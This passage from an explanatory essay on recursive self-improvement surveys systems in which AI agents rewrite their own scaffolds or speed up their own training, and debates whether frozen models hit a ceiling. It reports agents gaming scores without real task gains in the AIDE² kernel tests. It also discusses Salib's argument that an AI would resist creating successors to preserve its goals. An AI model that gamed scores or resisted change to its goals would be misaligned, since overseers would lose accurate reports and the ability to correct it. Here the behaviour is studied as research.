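3. One of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro, proposes an edit.
4. The software applies the edit, then runs and scores the new program.
5. It saves the program and its score in the database, where later rounds can build on it.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small routine that runs over and over, used to multiply large matrices during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide each multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimise such a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

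These two figures are rounded, but they allow a rough estimate of how much time a faster kernel could save. A kernel that does 1.23 times as much work in the same time saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, of its own running time. For this to take 1% off the total, the kernel must have accounted for about 0.01/0.19, or 5%, of Gemini's training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve would clearly have to find many other savings to keep making gains of this kind.

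The models that proposed the edits were frozen while they worked. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, contrasts AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries happen entirely at inference time, with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to the problem at hand. But the frozen models belong to Google's Gemini family, and AlphaEvolve sped up the training of new Gemini models.

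Whether this counts as recursive depends on where one draws the system's boundary. This result doesn't make AlphaEvolve alone meet the requirement, because a faster training kernel doesn't help it find the next edit. The larger system, which includes Google's researchers and model development process, might meet it, because Google could spend the saved time on more training, get a better Gemini and put that model inside AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with a better model inside it, which gives the last step some support. The step before it has less support, because the 1% saving shortens Gemini's training but doesn't by itself make Gemini more capable. The evidence shows at most one pass through what the blog post calls "the recursive loop in a single sentence", in which a model improves the code that trains it.

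Another possible route is to distil AlphaEvolve's progress back into the underlying language models, which would carry what the system found into new weights. DeepMind says it can do this, according to The Decoder. That would be a more direct link than saving training time, but the claim doesn't show that distillation made the next search better.

A lesser-known feature of AlphaEvolve fits the requirement better. Users can let the model suggest instructions for its own prompts, and the software evolves them in a separate database alongside the programs. The instructions help produce the next edit, so the improver itself changes during the search, without new weights or a successor.

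A-Evolve-Training, another system that *Live Science* describes, combines the two. Its task was to improve a separate 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds it tried different training techniques and used the results to change how it approached later experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. This might mean that the later experiments were better than the earlier ones, or only that there were more of them.

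### Whether an AI would see its successor as itself

The law professor Peter Salib questions whether a capable AI would want to improve itself at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI could threaten people by pursuing goals that conflict with theirs. He points out that an AI deciding whether to create, or become, something more capable faces the same danger. (He uses words such as "want" and "fear" for AI systems, but says that readers may take them as metaphors.)

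Salib's example is an AI whose training rewarded it for making paper clips. It learned to value bending metal into the right shape, which is close to the rewarded goal but not identical. Suppose this AI, AI1, trains a better system, AI2, with the same reward. AI2 discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, and learns to value casting. AI2 is an improvement as measured by the reward, but by AI1's values it wastes metal that could have been bent. The same problem arises if AI1 becomes AI2 by retraining itself. Salib concludes that an AI able to recognise this danger would not create an improved version until it knew how to pass on its goals.

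There is some evidence for the first step. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the available keys, although half were useless. So an AI can learn a goal that differs from the one its trainers rewarded. The experiment doesn't show that an AI would foresee its successor learning a different goal and refuse to build it.

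Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The prediction depends on that condition. AI companies now give their models a growing share of research on new models, but people still set the priorities, so what a model would choose on its own may have little effect on what it builds.

Salib says in a footnote that his argument is about preserving goals, not metaphysical identity. AI1 could have reason not to become AI2 even if it regarded AI2 as its own future self, much as a person might refuse a drug that would change what they care about. It could also have reason to build an AI2 that it regarded as a stranger, provided that AI2 would bend metal.

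Identity in this sense doesn't affect whether a system counts as recursively self-improving either. A system meets the definition if the changed version is better at making the next change. An agent that improved itself in this way would qualify even if it did so only because its developers told it to. If an agent mistook a worse successor for an improved version of itself, that would not qualify. To apply the definition, we need to specify which system we are following from one round to the next, but the system doesn't need to have a view on this.

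Salib makes motive part of what he means by self-improvement. In another footnote, he excludes tool-like AI systems that people use to improve AI but that have no grasp of their own goals. This would presumably exclude AlphaEvolve. The exclusion makes sense for his purpose, because he is answering an argument about rational agents that seek more ability to achieve their goals. It would be a mistake when judging what a system can do, because a program with no grasp of its own goals could still become better at improving itself.

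Salib's argument also implies, though he doesn't say so, that an AI reasoning as he expects would have less reason to avoid changing its scaffold than to avoid retraining. The danger he describes comes mainly from training, which can replace one set of learned goals with another, and he notes that nobody can easily find those goals among billions of parameters. An agent that only rewrites its scaffold keeps its weights, and with them whatever goals it has learned. It can also copy any goals in its prompt word for word, since they are written in plain language. The AI would still have some reason for caution. Salib warns that a large group of identical copies can behave in ways that don't match its members' goals, and a scaffold that ran hundreds of copies of one model could create that problem without changing any weights.

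## Experiments in which agents rewrote their own scaffolds

Since 2023, researchers have built several systems that rewrite an agent's scaffold around a frozen model. With capable models, the agents' benchmark scores have mostly gone up, in one case from 20% to 50% on a set of real software bugs. It is harder to tell whether any of these systems also got better at making improvements, which recursive self-improvement requires.

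A system can also seem to be learning when it is mostly making many attempts and keeping the best one. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* reports an experiment with robot skills in which, in all eight controlled comparisons, a model that revised its previous version of a skill did better than one that started afresh. It beat the best of several fresh attempts in only five of the eight.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing improvers from a common starting point, as does *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. The 2026 paper also recommends identifying any part of the search or evaluation that stays fixed. Experiments so far have only partly followed this advice.

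### A program that improves programs, applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short Python program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores the code, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the version that scores highest. Because the improver is also code, it can take itself as input, provided there is a function that scores improvers.

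Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by how good other programs were after it had worked on them. Suppose I is an improver, L is the language model, and each task consists of a starting program s and a function u that scores programs. The improver's score is then

û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all the tasks.

The first round of the loop works like this:

1. The original improver, I₀, receives its own source code and the scoring function û.
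2. It asks the model for rewritten versions of that code.
3. It lets each rewritten improver work on the tasks, and scores the programs that come out.
4. It returns the version with the highest score, which becomes I₁ and runs the next round.

The model may rewrite the procedure itself, so later rounds can follow a different one. The researchers chose the tasks, the scoring function and the number of rounds, and the model's weights never changed. This search quickly uses a lot of compute, since scoring a single candidate means running it on several tasks, each with its own model calls and test runs.

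The main task was a puzzle in which a program had to label new strings of ten bits after seeing labeled examples, some of them wrong. The correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. With GPT-4 as the model, the original improver averaged about 61% on unseen puzzles, and the average rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use various well-known search methods. Most often, the new version kept a list of its best attempts and expanded several of them. Zelikman and colleagues note that this resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffolding method published after GPT-4's training data ended.

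With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the openly available Mixtral, the improver got worse, and the average score fell over the rounds. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes suggested strategies such as replacing random bits of text in a few lines of code. A short program for the puzzle often still worked after such changes, but the improver's longer code didn't. Other runs got stuck because the selected improver returned the code it received unchanged.

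Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver that had gone through four rounds on the bit puzzle and tested it on five new tasks without further rewriting. The original and rewritten improvers started from the same program on each task. On 3-SAT, the problem of finding true and false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, the original improver's programs scored 21.2% and the rewritten improver's scored 75.1%. On a problem about splitting a network in two, the scores were 58.7% and 74.2%. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, they were nearly the same, at 20.6% and 22.1%.

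This is good evidence that the rewritten program was better at improving other programs, but it doesn't show that the program was better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. They also say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, but their reason is that the language model stays the same.

### Tests in place of proofs

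Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with benchmark scores. The system starts with a single agent that repairs software. The agent's scaffold is also software, so rewriting it is the same kind of task.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, and it had an editing tool that could only display or replace entire files. The agent could rewrite anything in its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. It couldn't change the weights of its model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the benchmarks the researchers had chosen, or the rules for keeping old versions and deciding which to build on.

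Each round of the experiment produced one new agent:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate frozen model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent edits its own code to add that improvement, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all.

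The rule for picking parents favours agents with high scores and few working children. If an agent has solved a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solved half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children and 0.05 after it has nine. An agent that solved only 20% and has no children also has a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore keeps selecting some mediocre agents that have no children yet.

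After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score on a sample of 50 tasks rose from 14% to 38%, with o3-mini doing the exercises. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, against 14.2% for the original. Part of the drop from 38% is probably due to the selection bias that usually comes from picking the best of many agents on a small sample.

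The agents made improvements that a human engineer would recognise. They changed the editing tool so it could show selected lines and replace a specific piece of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every rewrite, so the editor couldn't improve even when the agents it edited did. In the other, agents rewrote themselves, but the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive.

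| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (sample) | New agents that could still edit code | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | About $22,000 |
| Original agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | About $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | About $10,000 |

(The share of agents that could still edit code comes from the SWE-bench runs.)

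The first two rows are the most useful for deciding whether the agents became better at improving. Both versions had an archive and ran for the same number of rounds, but the full system finished about ten points higher on each benchmark and produced fewer broken agents. We would expect both results if later agents were better at editing code, including their own.

But the comparison has some weaknesses. The version without an archive also let agents rewrite themselves, and it produced broken agents as often as the version with a fixed editor, so self-rewriting alone doesn't explain the difference. The full system also cost more than twice as much, possibly because more of its agents survived the first ten tasks and needed further testing, so an equal number of rounds didn't mean an equal budget. Three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%, so a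 single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result there.

The comparison also does not have an early agent and a late agent modify the same starting code. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on what they call a key assumption, that an agent which gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for a programming agent, but fixing a bug in someone else's project is a different task from deciding how an agent should work.

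The improvements in task performance seem to be real. The model that diagnosed failures could see the hidden tests for the failed task, which might have let answers leak into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of such leaks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot.

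The gains carried over to other models less evenly. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored just over one percentage point higher than the original with either of the two Claude models that the researchers tried. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of general improvements, but the Polyglot result suggests that many of the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

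### An agent's own score and its descendants' scores

Choosing parents by their scores makes sense only if agents that do well on the benchmark also produce good successors, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's results give some reason to doubt that they do. Two of the ancestors of its best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always built on the highest scorer, as another 2025 system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, does. It reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30% on Polyglot, hardly better than the version with a fixed editor.

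The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues built in 2025, instead evaluates agents by their descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it combines the performance of all of an agent's descendants into a measure of that agent's potential for self-improvement. Wang and colleagues call this measure clade-level metaproductivity, after "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

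Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks, but its descendants score 30%, 35% and 40%. Agent B solves 35%, and its descendants score 40%, 45% and 50%. A search that selects agents by their own scores will keep building on A, while one that selects them by their descendants' scores will move to B. A's descendants could score worse than A if its code contained many special cases that help on the benchmark but break when edited.

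Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to this measure's true value for every agent could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice, the true value is unavailable because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The search has to estimate it from the descendants it has already produced, and can underrate a promising agent if its first two children happen to perform poorly.

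If one agent can outscore another on a benchmark but produce worse descendants, then an agent's benchmark score is a poor measure of how well it can improve itself.

Descendants' scores are an imperfect measure of that skill too. Children inherit their parent's code, so a parent with a good debugging tool may have high-scoring children even if it is bad at rewriting itself. An agent may also have successful descendants because it had a flaw that was easy to fix. To separate rewriting skill from these other causes, researchers would have to let A and B each rewrite the same third agent and compare the results.

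Human researchers also designed the rule for choosing ancestors. If that rule makes the Huxley-Gödel Machine search more efficiently than its predecessor, it was the researchers who improved the improvement process.

### Self-improvement outside programming

The Darwin Gödel Machine has an advantage over most agents because its task and its method of self-improvement are both programming. Getting better at marking essays wouldn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

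*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the program's next version. Because the meta agent is part of the program it edits, it can change how the system generates future changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each rewrite began with a diagnosis from a separate model, which followed a prompt the researchers had written. Like the older system, hyperagents keep an archive of earlier versions to build on.

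For the essay marker, a change to the task agent might be clearer marking criteria. A change to the meta agent might be an instruction to read the ten worst marking errors before proposing a change. The criteria help only with essays, but studying errors first could help with any task.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, with performance gains across domains. Such gains could come from a general skill at making improvements or from separate improvements within each domain. Researchers can test which by having an evolved meta agent and the original one each improve the same basic task agent in a new domain, with the same budget.

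The transfer experiment with STOP had much the same form and found large gains on some tasks. However, all of its tasks were small algorithmic problems that a program can score immediately, and transferring a skill between such problems is a much smaller step than transferring it from programming to marking essays.

### Putting a rewritten agent in charge

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, tested directly whether an agent produced by such a search was better at running the search (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

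In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a way to measure how well the code works and a fixed dollar budget. It revises the code until the money runs out, then hands in one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The system keeps the new scaffold only if its average score on data the research agent never sees while it works is higher than the best so far.

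The researchers chose the tasks, which covered machine learning, difficult optimisation puzzles and the design of agent scaffolds. The research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent that rewrote it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model changed. The outer agent could rewrite how the research agent searches, what it remembers and how it chooses which solution to submit, but not the rule for accepting a new version.

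In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last on the 85th attempt. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The grades are noisy, and with 99 attempts a few rewrites could score well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original tasks. This is strong evidence that the search found a better research agent. But the version accepted at the 47th attempt did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere.

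Many of the gains seem to come from spending the budget more sensibly. The starting agent always refined its best solution and put the whole history of the search into most of its prompts. The final agent switches among five strategies and reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to about 50 times shorter on the four benchmarks. Shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts. Not all of the new code was useful. One added rule, meant to stop the agent from picking a solution that scored well by luck, never changed the agent's choice in any of the benchmark runs.

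Some systems in these experiments have raised their scores without doing the task any better. Srikanth and colleagues looked for this on a separate set of tasks, speeding up small routines for graphics chips. The starting agent raised its score this way in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%.

Srikanth and colleagues call the main run recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the one that the next round edits. However, Weco's human-built agent made every edit, as in the reduced version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent makes every rewrite. The main run therefore shows only that the research agent got better at research.

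They then ran what they call an ignition test. They put the version accepted at the 47th attempt in charge of the outer loop and, for comparison, put the human-built agent in charge of an otherwise identical search. Both searches started from the same research agent and ran for 50 rounds, and they repeated each three times.

The average final grades were 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent came close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, while the human-built agent took about 40. That difference would be important if it held up, but the results varied a lot from run to run. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that a more decisive version would be prohibitively expensive.

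The comparison with a human-built agent is the right one for deciding whether the company should hand over the outer loop, but it is less suited to showing whether the rewriting made the agent a better improver. A better test of that would compare the discovered agent with the version it descended from, which had started out well behind the human-built agent on the ordinary tasks. If the discovered agent only tied with the human-built one, it could still have improved a lot over that starting version. A tie could also mean that the choice of scaffold in the outer loop makes little difference as long as the model is good.

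### Strong models, weak models and the freedom to choose a method

We may not learn much about better scaffolds from gains that began with a very basic one, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a test with stronger starting points, in which six leading models each edited their own scaffolds. Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Claude Opus 5 started at 84.5%, so even the smallest of these gains would have eliminated more than a third of its failures.

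Each model proposed and judged its own changes without help from another model. A mid-sized model gained a similar 8.3 points on the same benchmark. Strong models can therefore still benefit from changes to a good scaffold, at least on this benchmark, but the results are task scores and don't compare the models' ability to make the next change.

In all of these systems, people designed at least part of the improvement procedure. Xue and Yang (*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) asked whether a model does better if it chooses the procedure itself. In their experiments, one model, the optimiser, revised written instructions that another model, or another copy of the same one, used to do a task. The researchers fixed the goal, the data, the budget and the final test, but the optimiser could decide what evidence to look at, when to try out the instructions, how much to rewrite and when to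 stop.

They compared the free version with two fixed procedures. SkillOpt makes small edits in set stages and keeps only those that raise the score. GEPA maintains a population of candidate instructions and evolves them. With GPT-5.5 as the optimiser, the free version won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one, and lost one by 0.21 percentage points.

The largest gain came on LiveMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, with GPT-5.5 both revising the instructions and following them. Its score rose from 38.7% to 68.5%, compared with 50% for SkillOpt and 40.3% for GEPA. GPT-5.5 didn't already know how to write good instructions for these questions. When it had to rewrite them once, without trying anything out, the score fell to 34.7%.

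The result differed with weaker optimisers. The table gives the scores when a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, followed the instructions and three models took turns revising them. SearchQA is a set of questions that the model answers from search results.

| Task and score before any revision | Procedure | Qwen3.5-4B (weak) | Qwen3.5-27B (medium) | GPT-5.5 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, 30.6% | Optimiser's own | No valid action | 49.2% | 65.3% |
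| LiveMath, 30.6% | SkillOpt | 55.6% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| SearchQA, 66.9% | Optimiser's own | No valid action | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| SearchQA, 66.9% | SkillOpt | 65.8% | 71.6% | 72.2% |

The medium model did worse when it designed its own procedure than when it followed SkillOpt, by almost 10 points on the mathematics questions, but it still improved on the original instructions. The weak model couldn't produce a single valid command when it had to design its own procedure. Each score comes from one run, and the gap on the mathematics questions is 12 questions out of 124, so its exact size isn't reliable. However, the order was the same on both tasks.

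This fits STOP's results from three years earlier, when GPT-4 improved the improver and weaker models made it worse. In both cases, the freedom to change its methods helped a good model and hurt a weaker one. A fixed procedure seems to make up for some of the judgement that a weaker model lacks. Replacing the medium optimiser with GPT-5.5 added 16 points on the mathematics questions when the optimiser chose the procedure, but only about 2 points when SkillOpt set it.

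Xue and Yang's experiments don't show an improver getting better either. Each run produces better instructions for the task, but the procedure the optimiser worked out isn't saved for the next run. A system that kept its successful procedures and reused them would be a better candidate for recursive self-improvement.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take the result as support for their view that the frozen model limits how much rewriting a scaffold can help. The medium model's weakness is consistent with that, but its score of 49.2% can't have been the limit for those weights, because the same two models reached 58.9% on the same questions when SkillOpt supplied the procedure. The medium model's own choice of method kept its score well below what its weights could support.

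## Whether a frozen model sets a ceiling

A frozen model's ceiling is the best performance that any scaffold could get from it. No experiment can measure this directly, because that would require trying every possible scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue from general principles that a ceiling exists. Their conclusion follows from two assumptions, but it does not show how high the ceiling is.

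### Why gains must shrink

Suppose an agent revises a piece of code over many rounds, and V(z) is the quality of draft z on a scale from 0 to 1. The first draft is z₀. If each round t raises the expected quality by at least η_t, then after T rounds

E[V(z_T)] ≥ V(z₀) + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T.

Quality can't exceed 1, so the total gain can't exceed 1 − V(z₀). An agent that starts at 0.4 has 0.6 left to gain, so it can gain 0.1 in a round at most six times, or 0.01 at most sixty times. If it keeps improving indefinitely, its gains have to shrink towards zero.

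The agent may level off well below 1, because it can make only the changes in its reachable set. If the best draft it can reach has quality B, the total gain can't exceed B − V(z₀). To get past B, the agent has to enlarge the set.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this to a system with frozen weights W and a scaffold C that the system can rewrite. They make two assumptions:

- M1: rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set without changing the weights.
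- M2: there is a maximum quality, V*(W), that the system can't exceed with any scaffold the model can construct.

If both are true, the system levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise that limit. But the gains don't have to shrink steadily before then, because the system can keep expanding what it can reach.

In a hypothetical example, two agents start at 0.40 and use the same frozen model, which has a ceiling of 0.90. One keeps its scaffold unchanged, and its gain halves each round. The other builds a useful new tool each round, which keeps its gain at 0.10 per round until it reaches the ceiling.

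| Round | Quality with an unchanged scaffold | Quality with a new tool each round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.594 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.597 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.90 |

After one round the agents have identical weights and scores, but only one is close to its limit. Building tools doesn't guarantee the faster pattern, though. If each new tool helped only half as much as the one before, the second agent would also stop at 0.60. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues likewise say that growth of the reachable set is necessary but not sufficient for escaping diminishing returns.

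### What the assumptions leave open

A weak form of M1 is easy to accept. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies long numbers can get them right with a calculator, with no change to its weights. It is much less certain that an agent can keep finding additions as useful as the calculator.

M2 has a more serious problem, because it assumes the ceiling that the argument is supposed to establish. If V*(W) means the best quality possible with any scaffold the model can construct, then M2 is true by definition on a scale that stops at 1. The conclusion that the system levels off at or below V*(W) is then almost uninformative, since V*(W) might be 1. To make M2 informative, someone would have to show that the limit is well below 1 on some set of tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked their algebra with a computer proof checker, but they acknowledge that it can't verify M1 or M2 and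 that they have measured neither.

M2 also depends on what the scaffold may contain. If the agent can call a stronger model as a tool, the weaker model's weights don't set the limit. The same is true if the agent collects data and trains a small classifier to help with its work. One can say that the frozen weights set the ceiling only after excluding outside sources of skill like these or holding them constant.

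Whether improvement appears to have a ceiling also depends on the scale used to measure it. No system can improve without limit on a scale from 0 to 1, even one that retrains itself. But a small gain near the top of the scale can have large effects. Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 37% of such tasks. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises the completion rate to about 90%.

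The proof doesn't apply to measures with no obvious maximum, such as how many transactions a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues don't prove that improvement on these measures will level off, but they expect it to, partly because an agent that keeps optimising against the same tests will overfit to them and partly because the remaining errors get harder to fix.

They prove that picking the best answer from several agents can't exceed the best single agent's ceiling, but they define an agent's ceiling as its best result on any task. Suppose agent A can solve only the first of two tasks and agent B only the second. Each has a ceiling of 1 by this definition, so combining them doesn't raise the ceiling. But the pair solves both tasks if a reliable test can pick out the correct answers. Several scaffolds around one frozen model can therefore do better over a whole set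 of tasks than any one of them.

### A fixed processor with unlimited memory

A computer can do new things whenever someone installs a new program, even though its processor stays the same. A frozen model might work the same way, with the scaffold supplying the programs. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a frozen model can, in one sense, work this way.

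A model that reads a limited amount of text, and always gives the same output for the same input, is equivalent to a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of possible states. There are computations that no such machine can perform. Schuurmans connected a Google model with 540 billion weights, Flan-U-PaLM, to an external memory that stores pieces of text under names. A short program then runs this cycle:

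1. It fetches the next prompt from the memory and fills in any stored values that the prompt mentions.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a few assignments, such as a new value to store and the name of the prompt to use next.
3. The program finds these assignments by simple text matching and updates the memory.
4. If the next prompt is "halt", the program stops. Otherwise it starts again.

Schuurmans wrote a set of prompts that make this arrangement behave exactly like a known universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The machine has 15 states and 2 symbols, so the model has to respond correctly to at most 30 combinations. The model's weights did not change. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model without a separate memory, provided its written chain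 of reasoning can grow without limit.

So for every computable task, some scaffold would let such a model do it. In principle, the memory could even hold a far better AI system, and the frozen model could carry out that system's calculations one step at a time. A ceiling on what the model could do with any possible scaffold and unlimited time would therefore hardly depend on its weights.

But a computationally universal system can still be slow. If each call to the model took one second, a billion steps would take about 32 years, while an ordinary processor performs a billion simple operations in a second or less. Universality doesn't require skill at designing programs either. Schuurmans designed the prompts, and the model only had to follow them. A home computer from the 1980s would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, but nobody would expect it to design a better program for itself.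 If universality were enough, strong and weak models would be equally good at rewriting scaffolds, but in the STOP experiment they weren't.

M2 covers only scaffolds that the model can construct, which seems to exclude the better AI system. With unlimited time, though, this restriction wouldn't exclude much either, because an agent with a reliable test could generate programs at random until one passed. No real agent could search this way, since there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible 100-character programs even with only 50 different characters.

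The ceiling is therefore a more useful idea if it means the best performance a model can reach with a given amount of time and money. The weights affect this ceiling, because a better model needs fewer attempts to find a good program. But cheaper computing or a faster test would also raise it, without any change to the model.

### What culture did for human brains

People have gone from stone tools to spacecraft with little change in the basic design of their brains, a point that Yudkowsky also made about scientists. Writing, mathematical notation, laboratories and universities work somewhat like a scaffold. They let people store results, find mistakes and divide up work that no single person could do. If human brains have a ceiling, people were far below it for most of their history, and testing a person in the Stone Age wouldn't have shown how far.

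The comparison is too generous to a frozen model. The connections in a person's brain change as they learn, and the part that has stayed nearly constant is closer to a network's architecture and learning method than to its weights. A frozen model has to read anything new again each time it needs it, and can use only as much as fits into its input. People also differ, so they can catch each other's errors, while copies of one model are likely to miss the same ones.

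Human culture is therefore good evidence that a system with a fixed architecture can make a great deal of progress, but weaker evidence that one with fixed weights can. It still gives a reason not to be reassured by a ceiling, because a ceiling far above present performance leaves room for large and possibly dangerous gains.

### Whether current agents level off

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked whether scores levelled off over the four rounds of their bug-repair experiment. They used 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and ran each combination of model and prompt five times. They scored each attempt by the share of relevant tests that passed. The table gives the mean gain over the best score so far.

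| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (stronger) | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Sonnet's gain more than halves each time, as in the hypothetical agent with an unchanged scaffold. Haiku's falls sharply and then barely changes.

The experiment could show a decline even without a ceiling. The averages include bugs that the agent had already fixed, which can only add zeros, and the bugs left in each round are harder than the ones before. The software also stopped each run at its first full pass, so the runs that went well have no real later rounds.

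The published figures allow a rough correction for the zeros. With one of the three prompts, 113 of Sonnet's 275 runs still had room to improve before the second round, and 49 did before the fourth. If the mean gains come from these same runs, the gain per unfinished run fell from about 0.38 to 0.16. Solved bugs therefore explain only part of the decline. The rest could be because the remaining bugs were harder.

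Even a clean decline wouldn't test M1 or M2, because the agent never rewrote its scaffold. The experiment shows that the weights matter a lot when the scaffold stays the same. Sonnet fixed 85–89% of the bugs and Haiku fixed 44–49%, depending on the prompt, with a bug counted as fixed if at least 60% of its tests passed. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap a better scaffold could close.

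The researchers also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session was a series of commits (saved sets of changes) less than four hours apart, all with an AI system listed as co-author. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted per commit fell over the session. In a fitted model, each commit was typically about 77% the size of the one before.

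Human programmers show much the same pattern. In 9,395 sessions at the same company from 2021 and 2022, before it adopted AI tools, the corresponding figure was 86%. Programmers often make the main changes first and then tidy up, so the pattern can occur without a fixed limit on ability. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line commit can fix the worst bug in a program.

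Another comparison did not support the theory. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reasoned that a stronger model should keep more of the code it writes. They divided the net change in lines by the total lines added and deleted, and got about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and the less capable Claude Sonnet. They think the measure is at fault, because the models differed so much in the bug-repair experiment.

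### An experiment with one model and four scaffolds

None of these data come from a test in which the model stays the same and the scaffold changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose such an experiment but didn't run it. One frozen model would attempt the same tasks with four scaffolds:

- S0 has no tools.
- S1 lets the agent run tests.
- S2 also lets it search or retrieve code.
- S3 also lets it write its own tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

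The agent would complete every round, even after a success, which would remove both problems with the earlier experiment. The researchers would record the gain in each round and the coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes. Coverage is their practical substitute for the reachable set. If S2 solves tasks that S1 fails in the same large number of attempts, then searching the code probably expanded the agent's reachable set and didn't just save it time.

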